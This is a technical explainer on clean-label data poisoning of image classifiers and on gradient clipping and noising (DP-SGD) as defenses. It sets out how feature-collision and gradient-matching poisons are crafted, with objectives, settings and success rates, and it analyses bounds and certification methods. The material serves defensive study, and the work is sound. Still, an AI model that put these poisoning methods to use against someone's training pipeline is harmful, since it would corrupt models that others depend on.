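# Gradient clipping and noising as defenses against clean-label data poisoning

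## Clean-label poisons and training with clipped, noisy gradients

In clean-label data poisoning, an attacker adds slightly altered but correctly labeled examples to a model's training data so that the trained model gets one particular input wrong. Both the attack and the defense operate on gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts a model. Clipping gradients and adding noise to them limits how much any single example can change the model. Researchers at Google published the standard method, DP-SGD, in 2016 to protect the privacy of the people whose data are used in training. In 2020, a group at the universities of Maryland, Wisconsin and Toronto proposed using it against poisons, even at settings too weak to protect privacy. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

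### How a model learns from a batch of examples

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, a loss function $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ measures how badly the network currently does on that image. The per-example gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to every parameter at once:

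$$g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The gradient for example $i$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that example would change if that parameter moved a little. One can picture the gradient as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The arrow points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. Images that the network classifies correctly and confidently usually have shorter arrows than images it gets badly wrong.

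The usual training method, mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws a small group of examples at random, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) trained networks for 40 epochs in batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, which is about 390 steps per epoch. If an attacker has altered 1% of the pictures (500), a batch contains 1.3 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none.

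The formula does not limit how much one example can contribute. Suppose 127 images in a batch of 128 have gradients of length 0.1 and the last has a gradient of length 20. Even if the 127 gradients all pointed the same way, their sum would have length 12.7, so the one remaining image would have more influence on the update than all the others combined.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

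The victim collects data and trains a model on them. The attacker wants that model to give one specific test image, the target, a wrong label chosen in advance. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual threat model. The attacker can alter a small share of the training set, typically 1% (the poison budget), and can change each of those images only by an amount too small for people to notice. The attacker cannot change the labels or the target, and the attack should not affect the model's other predictions. An attack succeeds only if the model gives the target the attacker's label, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

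Researchers usually limit image changes with a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. One attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) worked with a bound of 2. Geiping and colleagues mostly used 8 or 16, and 32 in a few experiments.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary much more. Shafahi and colleagues give the attacker the victim's network and its parameters but not the rest of the training data, reasoning that many people build on the same few public networks. In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its random starting parameters or how the victim shuffles and randomly crops the images. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) give the attacker no access to the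 victim's model, so the attacker gathers similar data and trains substitute models. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme, because they want to measure the strongest threat. If the victim clips gradients and adds noise, this attacker knows about the defense because it is part of the training scheme.

Human review of labels doesn't catch clean-label poisons because their labels are correct. The easiest way to make a model misclassify a target would be to add the target to the training set with the wrong label and let the model memorize it, but a person checking the data would see, for example, a picture of a bird marked "dog" and remove it. A clean-label poison would be a picture of a dog marked "dog", which a reviewer would approve. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the dataset, since a program that collects training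 images from the web can pick up poisons posted there. Geiping and colleagues describe a luggage scanner that passes the attacker's bag as safe even though a human validated each of its training images.

Routine testing does not help much either, because the attack targets one input. In Shafahi and colleagues' main experiment, poisoning lowered test accuracy, initially 99.5%, by 0.2% on average. Clean-label attacks also differ from two better-known attacks in that they leave the test image unchanged. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker alters at test time, and a backdoor attack needs a trigger, such as a small white square, on the test image.

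### Feature collision

The earliest of these attacks on neural networks uses the network's internal representation of an image. Take the output of the layer just before the final classification: for an image $x$ it is a vector $f(x)$, the image's features, and the last layer draws straight boundaries between classes in the space of these vectors. The attacker picks a target $t$ and a base image $b$ from the class into which the target should fall, and computes a poison $p$:

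$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The left term pulls the poison's features onto the target's. The right term keeps the poison looking like the base image to a person, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Shafahi and colleagues solved this by alternating a small step toward the target in feature space with a small step back toward the base image in pixel space.

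Suppose the target is a fish and the base image is a dog. The poison looks like a dog, is labeled "dog", and sits next to the fish in feature space. When the victim retrains the last layer, the decision boundary rotates to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up on that side too. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees. When they retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a public network, a single poison caused the misclassification for each of 1,099 targets. They attributed this perfect success rate to the layer having 2,048 weights per class and only 1,801 training examples, which let it fit every example exactly, including the poison.

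This attack depends on $f$ staying fixed. When the same researchers trained every layer of a smaller network, a single poison failed because the early layers adjusted until the poison's features moved back among those of ordinary images in its class, while the target's features stayed where they were. They then used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. This worked about 60% of the time when they tried to get birds classified as dogs.

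Convex Polytope, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, does not require an exact collision with the target. It places several poisons around the target in feature space, because any linear classifier that puts all of them in one class must also put every point between them in that class. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives all the poisons equal weight, so that the target lies near the middle of the enclosed region rather than at its edge, and takes less than a tenth of the computing time.

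Zhu and colleagues also found that people may be able to spot some of these images. When they forced a collision in several networks at once, a fish's tail became visible in pictures of hooks, and in one case nearly a whole fish did.

### Gradient matching

A victim who trains from scratch starts from random parameters, so there are no settled features for the poison to collide with. Geiping and colleagues built their attack for this case. They began with what an unconstrained attacker would do, namely insert the target $x_t$ with the wrong label $y_{adv}$. Had the victim trained on that mislabeled image, its gradient would have been

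$$g_{adv} = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_t, y_{adv}).$$

A clean-label attacker cannot insert the image but can try to reproduce its effect. If the gradients of the poisons together point the way $g_{adv}$ points, every step that teaches the network about the poisons also teaches it to mislabel the target. With $P$ poisons, where poison $j$ is a training image $x_j$ plus a small perturbation $\Delta_j$ and has gradient $g_j$, the attacker minimizes

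$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\left\langle g_{adv},\; \sum_{j=1}^{P} g_j \right\rangle}{\|g_{adv}\| \cdot \left\|\sum_{j=1}^{P} g_j\right\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. To compute it, the attacker needs one ordinary network already trained on the task. The attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and optimizes the perturbations for 250 steps within the perturbation bound, then repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the best result. The attacker also has to apply random crops and flips to the poisons during this optimization, as the victim will in training. Without these augmentations, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 33%.

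The objective matches only the direction of the gradients, because their lengths change enormously during training and no small perturbation could match them at every stage. On an 18-layer ResNet, a version that also matched lengths succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 91% for direction alone. A theorem shows that if the training gradient and $g_{adv}$ stay aligned and the steps are small enough, each of the victim's training steps also lowers the loss on the mislabeled target. The attacker secures this alignment at only one fixed set of parameters, and the victim's network passes through thousands of others, so whether the alignment persists has to be measured. In the run that Geiping and colleagues plotted, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after an early phase on clean data.

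They also tested other objectives in the same procedure against networks trained from scratch. On the 18-layer ResNet, with a 1% poison budget, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the Bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. On a plain six-layer network the gap was much smaller, at 86%, 79% and 53%, but they had also doubled the perturbation bound from 16 to 32, so depth was not the only difference between the two tests. Aghakhani and colleagues point to an independent benchmark on TinyImageNet, a larger set of small pictures in 200 classes, where Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching in from-scratch training with a success rate of 44%, so the division between the two kinds of attack is not absolute.

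Poisoning success varies widely between targets, so a defense tested on only ten could look strong or weak depending on which ten were chosen. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes and training eight networks per combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations succeeded in all eight networks, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the networks.

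### DP-SGD, step by step

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, changed ordinary mini-batch training in two places. The trainer chooses a clipping norm $C$ and a noise multiplier $\sigma$ beforehand, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of about $B$ examples.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately.
3. Clip each one, which means scaling it down to length $C$ if it is longer and leaving it alone otherwise: $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|_2 / C)$.
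4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, and divide by $B$.
5. Move the parameters against the result, as in ordinary training.

In symbols, the fourth and fifth steps are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

In the earlier example of 127 short gradients and one of length 20, a clipping norm of 0.1 would leave the short ones unchanged and cut the long one to 0.1, so its image would count for no more than any other.

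Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, but it can still disrupt gradient matching. The attacker crafts the poisons so that the sum of their unclipped gradients points in a chosen direction. When the victim clips the longer gradients, their weight in the sum falls, which may change the sum's direction. If the poison gradients all have about the same length, or are all shorter than $C$, clipping preserves the direction of their sum.

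Clipping each example's gradient is different from clipping only the average gradient of the batch, which many people do anyway to keep training stable. Batch-level clipping limits the length of the whole step but not any one example's share of it, so an image that dominates the average before clipping dominates it just as much afterwards. Researchers who study poisoning have used the name "differentially private training" for both procedures. Geiping and colleagues, for example, clipped only the batch average when they tested differentially private training as a defense.

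In the convention used here, noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ is added to the summed gradients before dividing by $B$, so each entry of the averaged gradient carries noise of standard deviation $\sigma C/B$. Other papers define the noise differently. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), a study of lower bounds in private learning, adds the noise to the average and uses a $\sigma$ that already includes the clipping norm. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) prints an algorithm in which the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, with no $C$ and no division by batch size. One of its settings was $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.01$ with batches of 100. Under the convention used here, the noise on each entry of the averaged gradient would have standard deviation 0.0004. Under a literal reading of the printed algorithm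 it would be 0.01, which is 25 times as much. The experiments used the TensorFlow-Privacy library, so the code that ran may have differed from the printed algorithm. A noise multiplier taken from one paper and used in another can easily be wrong by a factor of this size.

The "DP" in DP-SGD stands for differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. Abadi and colleagues calculated that a noise multiplier of 4, with batches of 1% of the data and 10,000 steps, gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Tests against poisoning often use far smaller multipliers, down to 0.001, because noise often reduces a model's accuracy markedly, as the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine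 Learning* (2025) reports.

### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues proposed clipping and noising gradients as a defense against poisoning in February 2020. Most defenses at the time relied on sanitization, in which the victim looks for suspicious examples and deletes them before or during training. That requires knowing roughly what a poison looks like, and clean-label poisons look like the rest of the training data. In a later test by Geiping and colleagues, an outlier filter that deleted 500 images from a set poisoned by gradient matching caught 248 of the poisons, while deleting 500 at random would have caught 200.

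Hong and colleagues proposed leaving the poisons in the training data and limiting their effect on the model. They had found that the gradients of poisoned examples tended to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They used the term gradient shaping for any training rule that bounds the length of gradients and reduces the differences in their direction before the model updates. Such a rule treats every example alike, so the victim does not have to know which images are poisons, which attack produced them, or whether there are any.

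Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD, an existing algorithm, to test whether constraining the length and direction of gradients was a feasible defense, and left the design of a better mechanism to future work. DP-SGD limits the length of gradients by clipping them. Its effect on direction is less clear, because clipping doesn't change the direction of any individual gradient, and the noise averages to zero and disturbs clean and poisoned contributions alike. Hong and colleagues argued that noise keeps the gradients of many poisons from adding up along one line, but granted that an attacker can cancel this effect by adding enough further poisons. They ignored the privacy accounting and searched for values of $C$ and $\sigma$ that would stop poisons with little loss of accuracy.

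## How far a poisoned example can move a clipped and noised model

Per-example clipping limits how much one training image can contribute to an update. We can use this limit to calculate an upper limit on how far a set of poisons can push a model over a whole training run, and how much noise the victim would need to mask that push.

### The push from one poison and from many

In the DP-SGD update, a poison with clipped gradient $\bar g_p$ contributes $-\frac{\eta}{B}\bar g_p$ to the step. Clipping guarantees that $\bar g_p$ is no longer than $C$, so one appearance of the poison moves the parameters by at most $\eta C/B$. Each poison appears about once per epoch. The length of a sum of vectors cannot exceed the sum of their lengths, so over $E$ epochs the combined push of $P$ poisons is at most

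$$\frac{\eta C}{B}\, P E.$$

This limit is proportional to the number of poisons and the number of epochs. The poisons reach it only if all their clipped gradients have length $C$ and point in the same direction throughout training.

Geiping and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs in batches of 128, which works out to 15,625 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, $C = 1$ and no momentum, one appearance of a poison would move the model by at most 0.1/128, or 0.00078. Its 40 appearances would add up to at most 0.031, and 500 poisons (a 1% budget) whose gradients all point the same way would move the model by up to 15.6.

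These are distances in parameter space, and their effect on the target depends on how steeply its loss changes along the way. Suppose the network gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.01%, which is a loss of 9.2 on the mislabeled target, and that the gradient of this loss has length 5. Raising the probability to 50% means lowering the loss by 8.5, so by a straight-line estimate the model has to move about 1.7 in the most favorable direction. About 55 fully aligned poisons could do that. The gradient length of 5 is invented, and the slope flattens as the loss falls, so a real attacker would need more poisons. Still, a push of 15.6 is about nine times the estimated distance.

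### How much noise would cover the push

At every step the noise moves each parameter by a random amount with standard deviation $\eta\sigma C/B$. These moves are independent, so their variances add and the standard deviation after $T$ steps is only $\sqrt{T}$ times larger. In the example $\sqrt{T}$ is 125, so the standard deviation is about $0.098\sigma$ along any one direction, including the one the attacker cares about.

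The poisons' push equals one standard deviation of the noise when $PE = \sigma\sqrt{T}$. Since $T = NE/B$ for $N$ training images, the number of poisons at which this happens is

$$P^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{BE}},$$

or about $3.1\sigma$ in the example. The learning rate and the clipping norm have dropped out. If every poison gradient is long enough to be at the limit, a smaller $C$ shortens the push and the noise equally, and the attacker's position relative to the noise stays the same. Longer training helps the attacker, because the push grows with $E$ and the noise only with $\sqrt{E}$. Stopping after 10 epochs would double $P^*$.

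| Noise multiplier $\sigma$ | Noise along one direction (standard deviation) | Total length of the noise, 11 million parameters | Aligned poisons that match one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00098 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.0098 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 324 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1,300 | 12.5 |
| 160 | 15.6 | 52,000 | 500 |

With a noise multiplier of 1, a single poison shifts the final model by about a third of a standard deviation of the noise. If the shift adds to the noise, the bell curves with and without the poison overlap so much that no training outcome becomes more than about 13 percentage points more likely. Ten aligned poisons shift the curve by 3.2 standard deviations, which raises that limit to 89 points, and five hundred shift it by 160. A formal privacy guarantee also weakens with each added poison, because the noise has to mask their combined effect. This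 property is called group privacy.

At a noise multiplier of 0.01, which is typical of the settings tested against poisons, a single fully aligned poison would move the model by 32 standard deviations of the noise, too far for the noise to hide. Any protection at such settings has to come mostly from clipping, or from poisons that fall far short of full alignment.

Matching 500 aligned poisons would take a noise multiplier of 160, which is too much for any network to learn anything useful. The victim does not know the attacker's direction and has to add noise equally in all directions. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million parameters, so the total length of the noise is about 3,300 times its size along any one direction, or roughly $324\sigma$. In a single step at $\sigma = 1$, the noise added to the summed gradients has a length of about 3,300, while the sum of the 128 clipped gradients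 has a length of at most 128. Training can still work only because the useful part of the update points in a similar direction from one step to the next and the noise does not.

### What weakens the push in practice

The worked example assumes a constant learning rate. Geiping and colleagues instead cut the rate tenfold at epochs 14, 24 and 35, so most of the movement happens in the first 14 epochs. With their schedule, the 500 poisons can push the model by at most 5.9, down from 15.6. The noise along one direction also shrinks, to $0.058\sigma$, and $P^*$ rises from about $3\sigma$ to about $5\sigma$.

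They also used momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each gradient into later steps and so multiplies its eventual effect by up to ten. Momentum does the same to the noise that the victim adds, so the size of the gradients relative to the noise hardly changes. Their weight decay, which pulls all parameters slightly toward zero, makes the effects of early gradients and early noise fade together.

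Imperfect alignment matters more. If the poison gradients have an average cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the attacker's direction, the push along that direction falls to a tenth and $P^*$ rises tenfold, to about $31\sigma$. The push from 500 poisons is still 16 times the noise at $\sigma = 1$. But in the invented example of a target gradient of length 5, the attacker would need about 550 poisons to change the label, slightly more than the whole budget. If only some of the poisons contribute, the effective number is even smaller.

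The clean images also counteract the poisons. If the clipped gradients of the 49,500 clean training images have an average component of just 1% of $C$ against the attacker's direction, they roughly cancel 500 fully aligned poisons. The negative alignment in Geiping and colleagues' run on clean data suggests that clean images do tend to oppose the attacker. But this opposition weakens as the network fits the clean images and their gradients shrink, and clipping also shortens the largest clean gradients.

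A clean-label poison can shift a training step by more than its own gradient does, because it replaces an unaltered image that would also have contributed a gradient. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the replacement shifts the step by up to $2\eta C/B$, twice the most the poison can contribute by itself.

### Clipping the batch instead of the example

All of these limits depend on clipping each example separately. Batch-level clipping limits only the length of the whole step, to $\eta C$. In the worked example this is 0.1, or 128 times the per-example limit of 0.00078, and one image that dominates its batch can account for nearly all of it.

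Suppose a batch has 127 clean gradients of length 0.1 that all point in the same direction and one poison gradient of length 20 at a right angle to them. Their sum has a component of 12.7 in the clean direction and 20 in the poison's direction. Batch-level clipping at $C = 0.1$ shortens the average gradient by almost half but doesn't change the ratio of these components, so the step still points mostly in the poison's direction. Per-example clipping at the same $C$ cuts the poison's component of the sum to 0.1 and leaves the clean component at 12.7.

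Batch-level clipping also takes effect less often than per-example clipping. An average cannot be longer than the longest gradient in it, and it is usually much shorter because gradients of different images partly cancel. A clipping norm of $C = 1$ that would shorten several per-example gradients in a batch may never shorten their average.

Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training with the clipping norm fixed at 1 and varied only the noise, citing Hong and colleagues for the view that noise is the part of DP-SGD that stops poisons. They clipped each batch's gradient as a whole to save computation, so the limit of 15.6 does not apply to their experiment. About 72% of batches of 128 would contain at least one of 500 poisons, and with steps of up to 0.1, those batches could together move the model by more than 1,100.

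### When an ordinary training step also teaches the wrong label

The direction of a step decides whether it helps the attacker. Proposition 1 in *Witches' Brew*, the theorem behind gradient matching, limits how large a training step can be and still lower the loss on the mislabeled target. Call that loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$; its gradient is $g_{adv}$. Let $g$ be the training gradient that the victim follows, which includes the clean images, and let $\gamma$ be the angle between $g$ and $g_{adv}$. Assume that $g_{adv}$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. A standard result in optimization, the descent lemma, then gives

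$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta - \eta g) \le \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta) - \eta\,\|g_{adv}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|g\|^2.$$

The middle term is the gain from moving downhill, and the last is the most that the curvature of the loss can take back. The gain is larger, and the loss on the mislabeled target falls, whenever

$$\eta L < 2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|g_{adv}\|}{\|g\|}.$$

*Witches' Brew* derives the same ratio in its appendix, with a stricter constant in place of the 2, but the proposition in its main text has the ratio upside down, with $\|g\|$ on top. A one-parameter model shows the error. Let $\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \theta^2/2$, so that $L = 1$, and start at $\theta = 1$, where $g_{adv} = 1$. If the training gradient is 10, the printed condition, with its constant set to 0.9, allows any learning rate below 9. A learning rate of 1 moves the parameter from 1 to −9 and raises the adversarial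 loss from 0.5 to 40.5. The corrected condition allows only rates below 0.2, even with the larger constant 2.

With the ratio corrected, long training gradients make the attacker's condition harder to meet. As the network fits its training images, $g$ usually shrinks, while $g_{adv}$ stays long for as long as the network is confident in the target's true class, so a small positive cosine can be enough. Geiping and colleagues likewise note that the sign of the alignment matters more than its size. The second part of the proposition assumes that the cosine stays above some fixed positive value from a certain step onward. In that case $g_{adv}$ shrinks to zero and the network converges to a stationary point of $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, but the target may not have the attacker's label there.

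Batch-level clipping shortens the step without changing $\gamma$, so it can only make the condition easier to satisfy. Each step lowers the loss by less, which slows the attack, but a step that would help the attacker without clipping still does so after clipping.

Per-example clipping changes the relative weights of the images in the sum, so it can change $\gamma$. If the poisons have the longest gradients in the batch, clipping reduces their weight and $\cos\gamma$ falls. If clean images that oppose the attacker have the longest gradients, clipping raises $\cos\gamma$.

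Noise doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it increases the curvature term. With $d$ parameters, it adds $d\sigma^2C^2/B^2$ to the expected value of $\|g\|^2$. For 11 million parameters, $\sigma = 1$, $C = 1$ and batches of 128, that is about 670, while the clipped average itself contributes at most 1. The attacker's guarantee then holds only for much smaller steps. However, the same extra term appears when the descent lemma is applied to the victim's own training loss, so the noise also hinders the rest of training, which reduces the model's accuracy. Using $L$ for every direction overstates the damage to both losses, because the loss of a real network is nearly flat in most directions.

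### Poisons with short gradients

A poison can satisfy the attacker's condition with a short gradient. The gradient-matching objective compares only directions, so dividing every poison gradient by 100 leaves the objective's value unchanged. If the resulting gradients are all shorter than $C$, per-example clipping does not change them.

Poisons with gradients too short to be clipped also move the model less. With gradients of length 0.05 and $C = 1$, the 500 poisons in the worked example can move the model by at most 0.78. The victim scales the noise to $C$, not to the length of the poisons' gradients, so matching one standard deviation of the noise takes about $60\sigma$ poisons instead of $3\sigma$. The victim could raise $C$ to add more noise relative to the short poisons, but the model would lose more accuracy. Lowering $C$ enough to clip the poisons would also clip every clean gradient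 of the same length.

An attacker who matches the length of $g_{adv}$ as well as its direction has less freedom. This attack tries to make the average poison gradient equal to $g_{adv}$, which requires at least one poison's gradient to be at least as long as $g_{adv}$. If $g_{adv}$ is longer than $C$, clipping shortens that gradient. Geiping and colleagues found that length matching worked better only in thin versions of the 18-layer ResNet, with a base width below 16 channels instead of the usual 64. In networks of ordinary width, matching direction alone is the stronger attack, and clipping may never shorten its poison gradients.

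### A worst-case bound that follows training

The displacement limit covers only what the poisons add directly. Once a poison has shifted the parameters, the gradients of clean images in every later batch also change, which can amplify or correct the shift. Clipping alone limits this indirect effect very loosely. Every clipped gradient in a batch could in principle reverse, so two runs that differ in a single poison could drift apart by up to $2\eta C$, or 0.2, at each step.

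Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, track the direct and indirect effects together. Instead of one value per parameter, their method keeps an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed poisoning. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Start from the current parameter intervals, which have zero width before the first step.
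2. Run each image through the network with intervals in place of numbers, to get a lower and an upper bound on every entry of its gradient.
3. Combine these bounds across the batch, assuming that the attacker controls up to $n$ of its images.
4. Update both ends of each parameter's interval with the worst cases.

For an attacker who may replace images with anything at all, the third step needs clipping, because one arbitrary image could otherwise have a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues clip element by element: they cut any gradient entry above $\kappa$ down to $\kappa$ and raise any entry below $-\kappa$ to $-\kappa$. To find the largest possible value of the averaged gradient for one parameter, the method drops the $n$ images with the smallest upper bounds and puts $n$ images at the limit in their place:

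$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\text{sum of the } B-n \text{ largest upper bounds} + n\kappa\right).$$

The term $n\kappa/B$ corresponds to $C/B$ in the earlier arithmetic, but $\kappa$ limits each entry of the gradient, while $C$ limits its length. A gradient with 11 million entries, each within $\pm\kappa$, can have a length of about $3{,}300\kappa$, so $\kappa$ would have to be about 0.0003 to guarantee a length of at most 1. Element-wise clipping can also change a gradient's direction. For example, with $\kappa = 1$, the gradient (3, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.5).

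A clean-label attacker can change pixels only within a perturbation bound, so the method can also run intervals for the altered pixels through the network, which keeps the gradient bounds finite without clipping. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method and lists clipping as an optional parameter.

After training, the intervals can certify the prediction for an individual test image. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed poisoning could have changed the prediction. The displacement limit cannot provide this certificate because it doesn't show how moving the model a given distance affects the target. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the network, the data and the training settings, and it doesn't require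 noise. It applies only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training images.

The method's bounds are loose because it lets the attacker choose the worst $n$ images separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same images for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on a classifier with ten parameters, trained on 128 points, where the attacker could flip one label. After only 14 steps, the method's intervals had a total width of 340. An exact calculation gave 15.3 but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds, and trying every possible flip confirmed that each parameter could reach its exact limits. The fast method therefore overstated the total width by a factor of 22.

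On a larger problem, they fine-tuned only the last layer of a small network on retinal scans, for two epochs in batches of 6,000. Certified accuracy fell below its level before fine-tuning once the attacker could alter about 500 images per batch by more than 0.02 (about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, if pixel values run from 0 to 1).

From-scratch training on CIFAR-10 is much further from these conditions. A certificate for a given number of poisons in the whole dataset has to allow for all of them landing in one batch, so with 500 poisons and batches of 128, it must treat every image in a batch as poisoned. Sosnin and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version for attackers who cannot control the order of the data. In the worked example, with random batches, there is about a 99% chance that no batch in the run contains more than nine of the 500 poisons, so a bound with $n = 9$ would usually apply.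 The intervals would still have to stay narrow through 15,625 steps, and Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs.

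## Measurements of the gradients that poisoned examples produce

Clipping helps most when poisoned examples have larger gradients than clean ones. Hong and colleagues proposed gradient shaping because they had measured this difference, mainly on FashionMNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. But most of the poisons they measured had wrong labels, and later work on gradient-matching poisons found different results.

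### Coats over dresses and white squares

Hong and colleagues used simple image edits to imitate two kinds of poisoning. For feature collision, they overlaid a picture of a coat on a picture of a dress and labeled the result "dress", with a ratio $\alpha$ setting how strongly the coat showed. For what they call feature insertion, in which the model learns to associate a new feature with the attacker's label, they pasted a white square into the top-left corner of 1% of the training images and labeled them all "coat". The square ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14 pixels, on images 28 pixels wide.

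They used the overlays in two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic-regression classifier from scratch for 40 epochs on 10,800 images of dresses and coats plus 100 overlays. In the second, they retrained a network with two hidden layers, already trained on all of FashionMNIST, for 20 epochs with the same 100 overlays. They also retrained that network for 20 epochs with the white-square images.

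In each epoch they averaged the gradients of the poisons into one vector, $\bar g_p$, and those of the clean images into another, $\bar g_c$. They then computed the ratio of the vectors' lengths, $\|\bar g_p\|/\|\bar g_c\|$, and their cosine similarity.

With the overlays, the average poison gradient was longer than the average clean gradient in both models, and the cosine similarity between them was negative. The ratio of their lengths was larger in retraining because the network already fitted the clean images, so their gradients had become small. As $\alpha$ approached 1 in the retraining experiment, the ratio grew and the cosine similarity approached −1. With the white squares, the gap was large in the early epochs, but both the ratio and the cosine similarity had fallen toward zero by the end of retraining. Hong and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned the square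 as a new feature without much conflict with what it had already learned.

The formula for logistic regression explains the overlay results. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that image $x$ shows a dress, and let $y$ be 1 for the label "dress" and 0 for "coat". Leaving out the bias term, the gradient is

$$g = (p - y)\,x.$$

If the model gives a coat a 2% chance of being a dress, the gradient is $0.02x$ when the label is "coat" and $-0.98x$ when the label is "dress". The wrong label makes the gradient 49 times as long and reverses its direction. An overlay with $\alpha = 1$ is a coat with the label "dress".

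The long, opposed gradients in these experiments came mainly from wrong labels, which clean-label poisons don't have. The faint overlays are the closest to clean-label poisons, and in the logistic-regression experiment both measurements fluctuated more at $\alpha = 0.1$ than at $\alpha = 1$. In a table of existing attacks, Hong and colleagues also list large differences in gradient length for the clean-label attacks of Shafahi and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. They expected these differences based on their results with overlays and squares, and did not measure the attacks themselves.

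### The same measurements with DP-SGD

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison for three actual attacks, with and without DP-SGD or its counterpart for Adam. They averaged each ratio over training and used a clipping norm of 4 throughout.

| Attack | Data | Number of poisons | Length ratio, ordinary training | Length ratio, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision with one poison | Purchase-100 | 1 | 7.46 | 1.14 |
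| Random label flipping | FashionMNIST dresses and coats | 4,320 | 2.527 | 2.221 |
| Steinhardt and colleagues' attack | FashionMNIST dresses and coats | 4,320 | 2.497 | 3.645 |

Only the one-poison attack in the table is a clean-label attack. It uses the method of Shafahi and colleagues on records of customers' purchases, sorted into 100 classes. The ratios come from retraining on a single target, for which the attack succeeded with ordinary SGD and failed with DP-SGD at a noise multiplier of 0.1. Over the 50 epochs, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity also fell from 0.073 to 0.01, which Hong and colleagues describe as a more stable orientation. A stable cosine similarity can still be low, so this does not show that the poison's gradient turned toward the clean gradients.

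Clipping alone probably did not reduce the ratio from 7.46 to 1.14, a factor of 6.5. For a linear classifier with 100 inputs between 0 and 1, no gradient can be longer than about 14, so clipping to length 4 shortens a gradient by a factor of 3.6 at most. The rest of the fall may come from the noise, or from a larger clean average if the model fitted the data less well. Hong and colleagues do not state whether they recorded gradients before or after adding noise. If they recorded them afterwards, both averages contain noise of similar size, which pulls the ratio toward 1. The model has about 10,100 parameters, and the cosine similarity of two independent random vectors with that many entries has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as the reported figure. This could be a coincidence, but the measurements may mostly reflect the noise.

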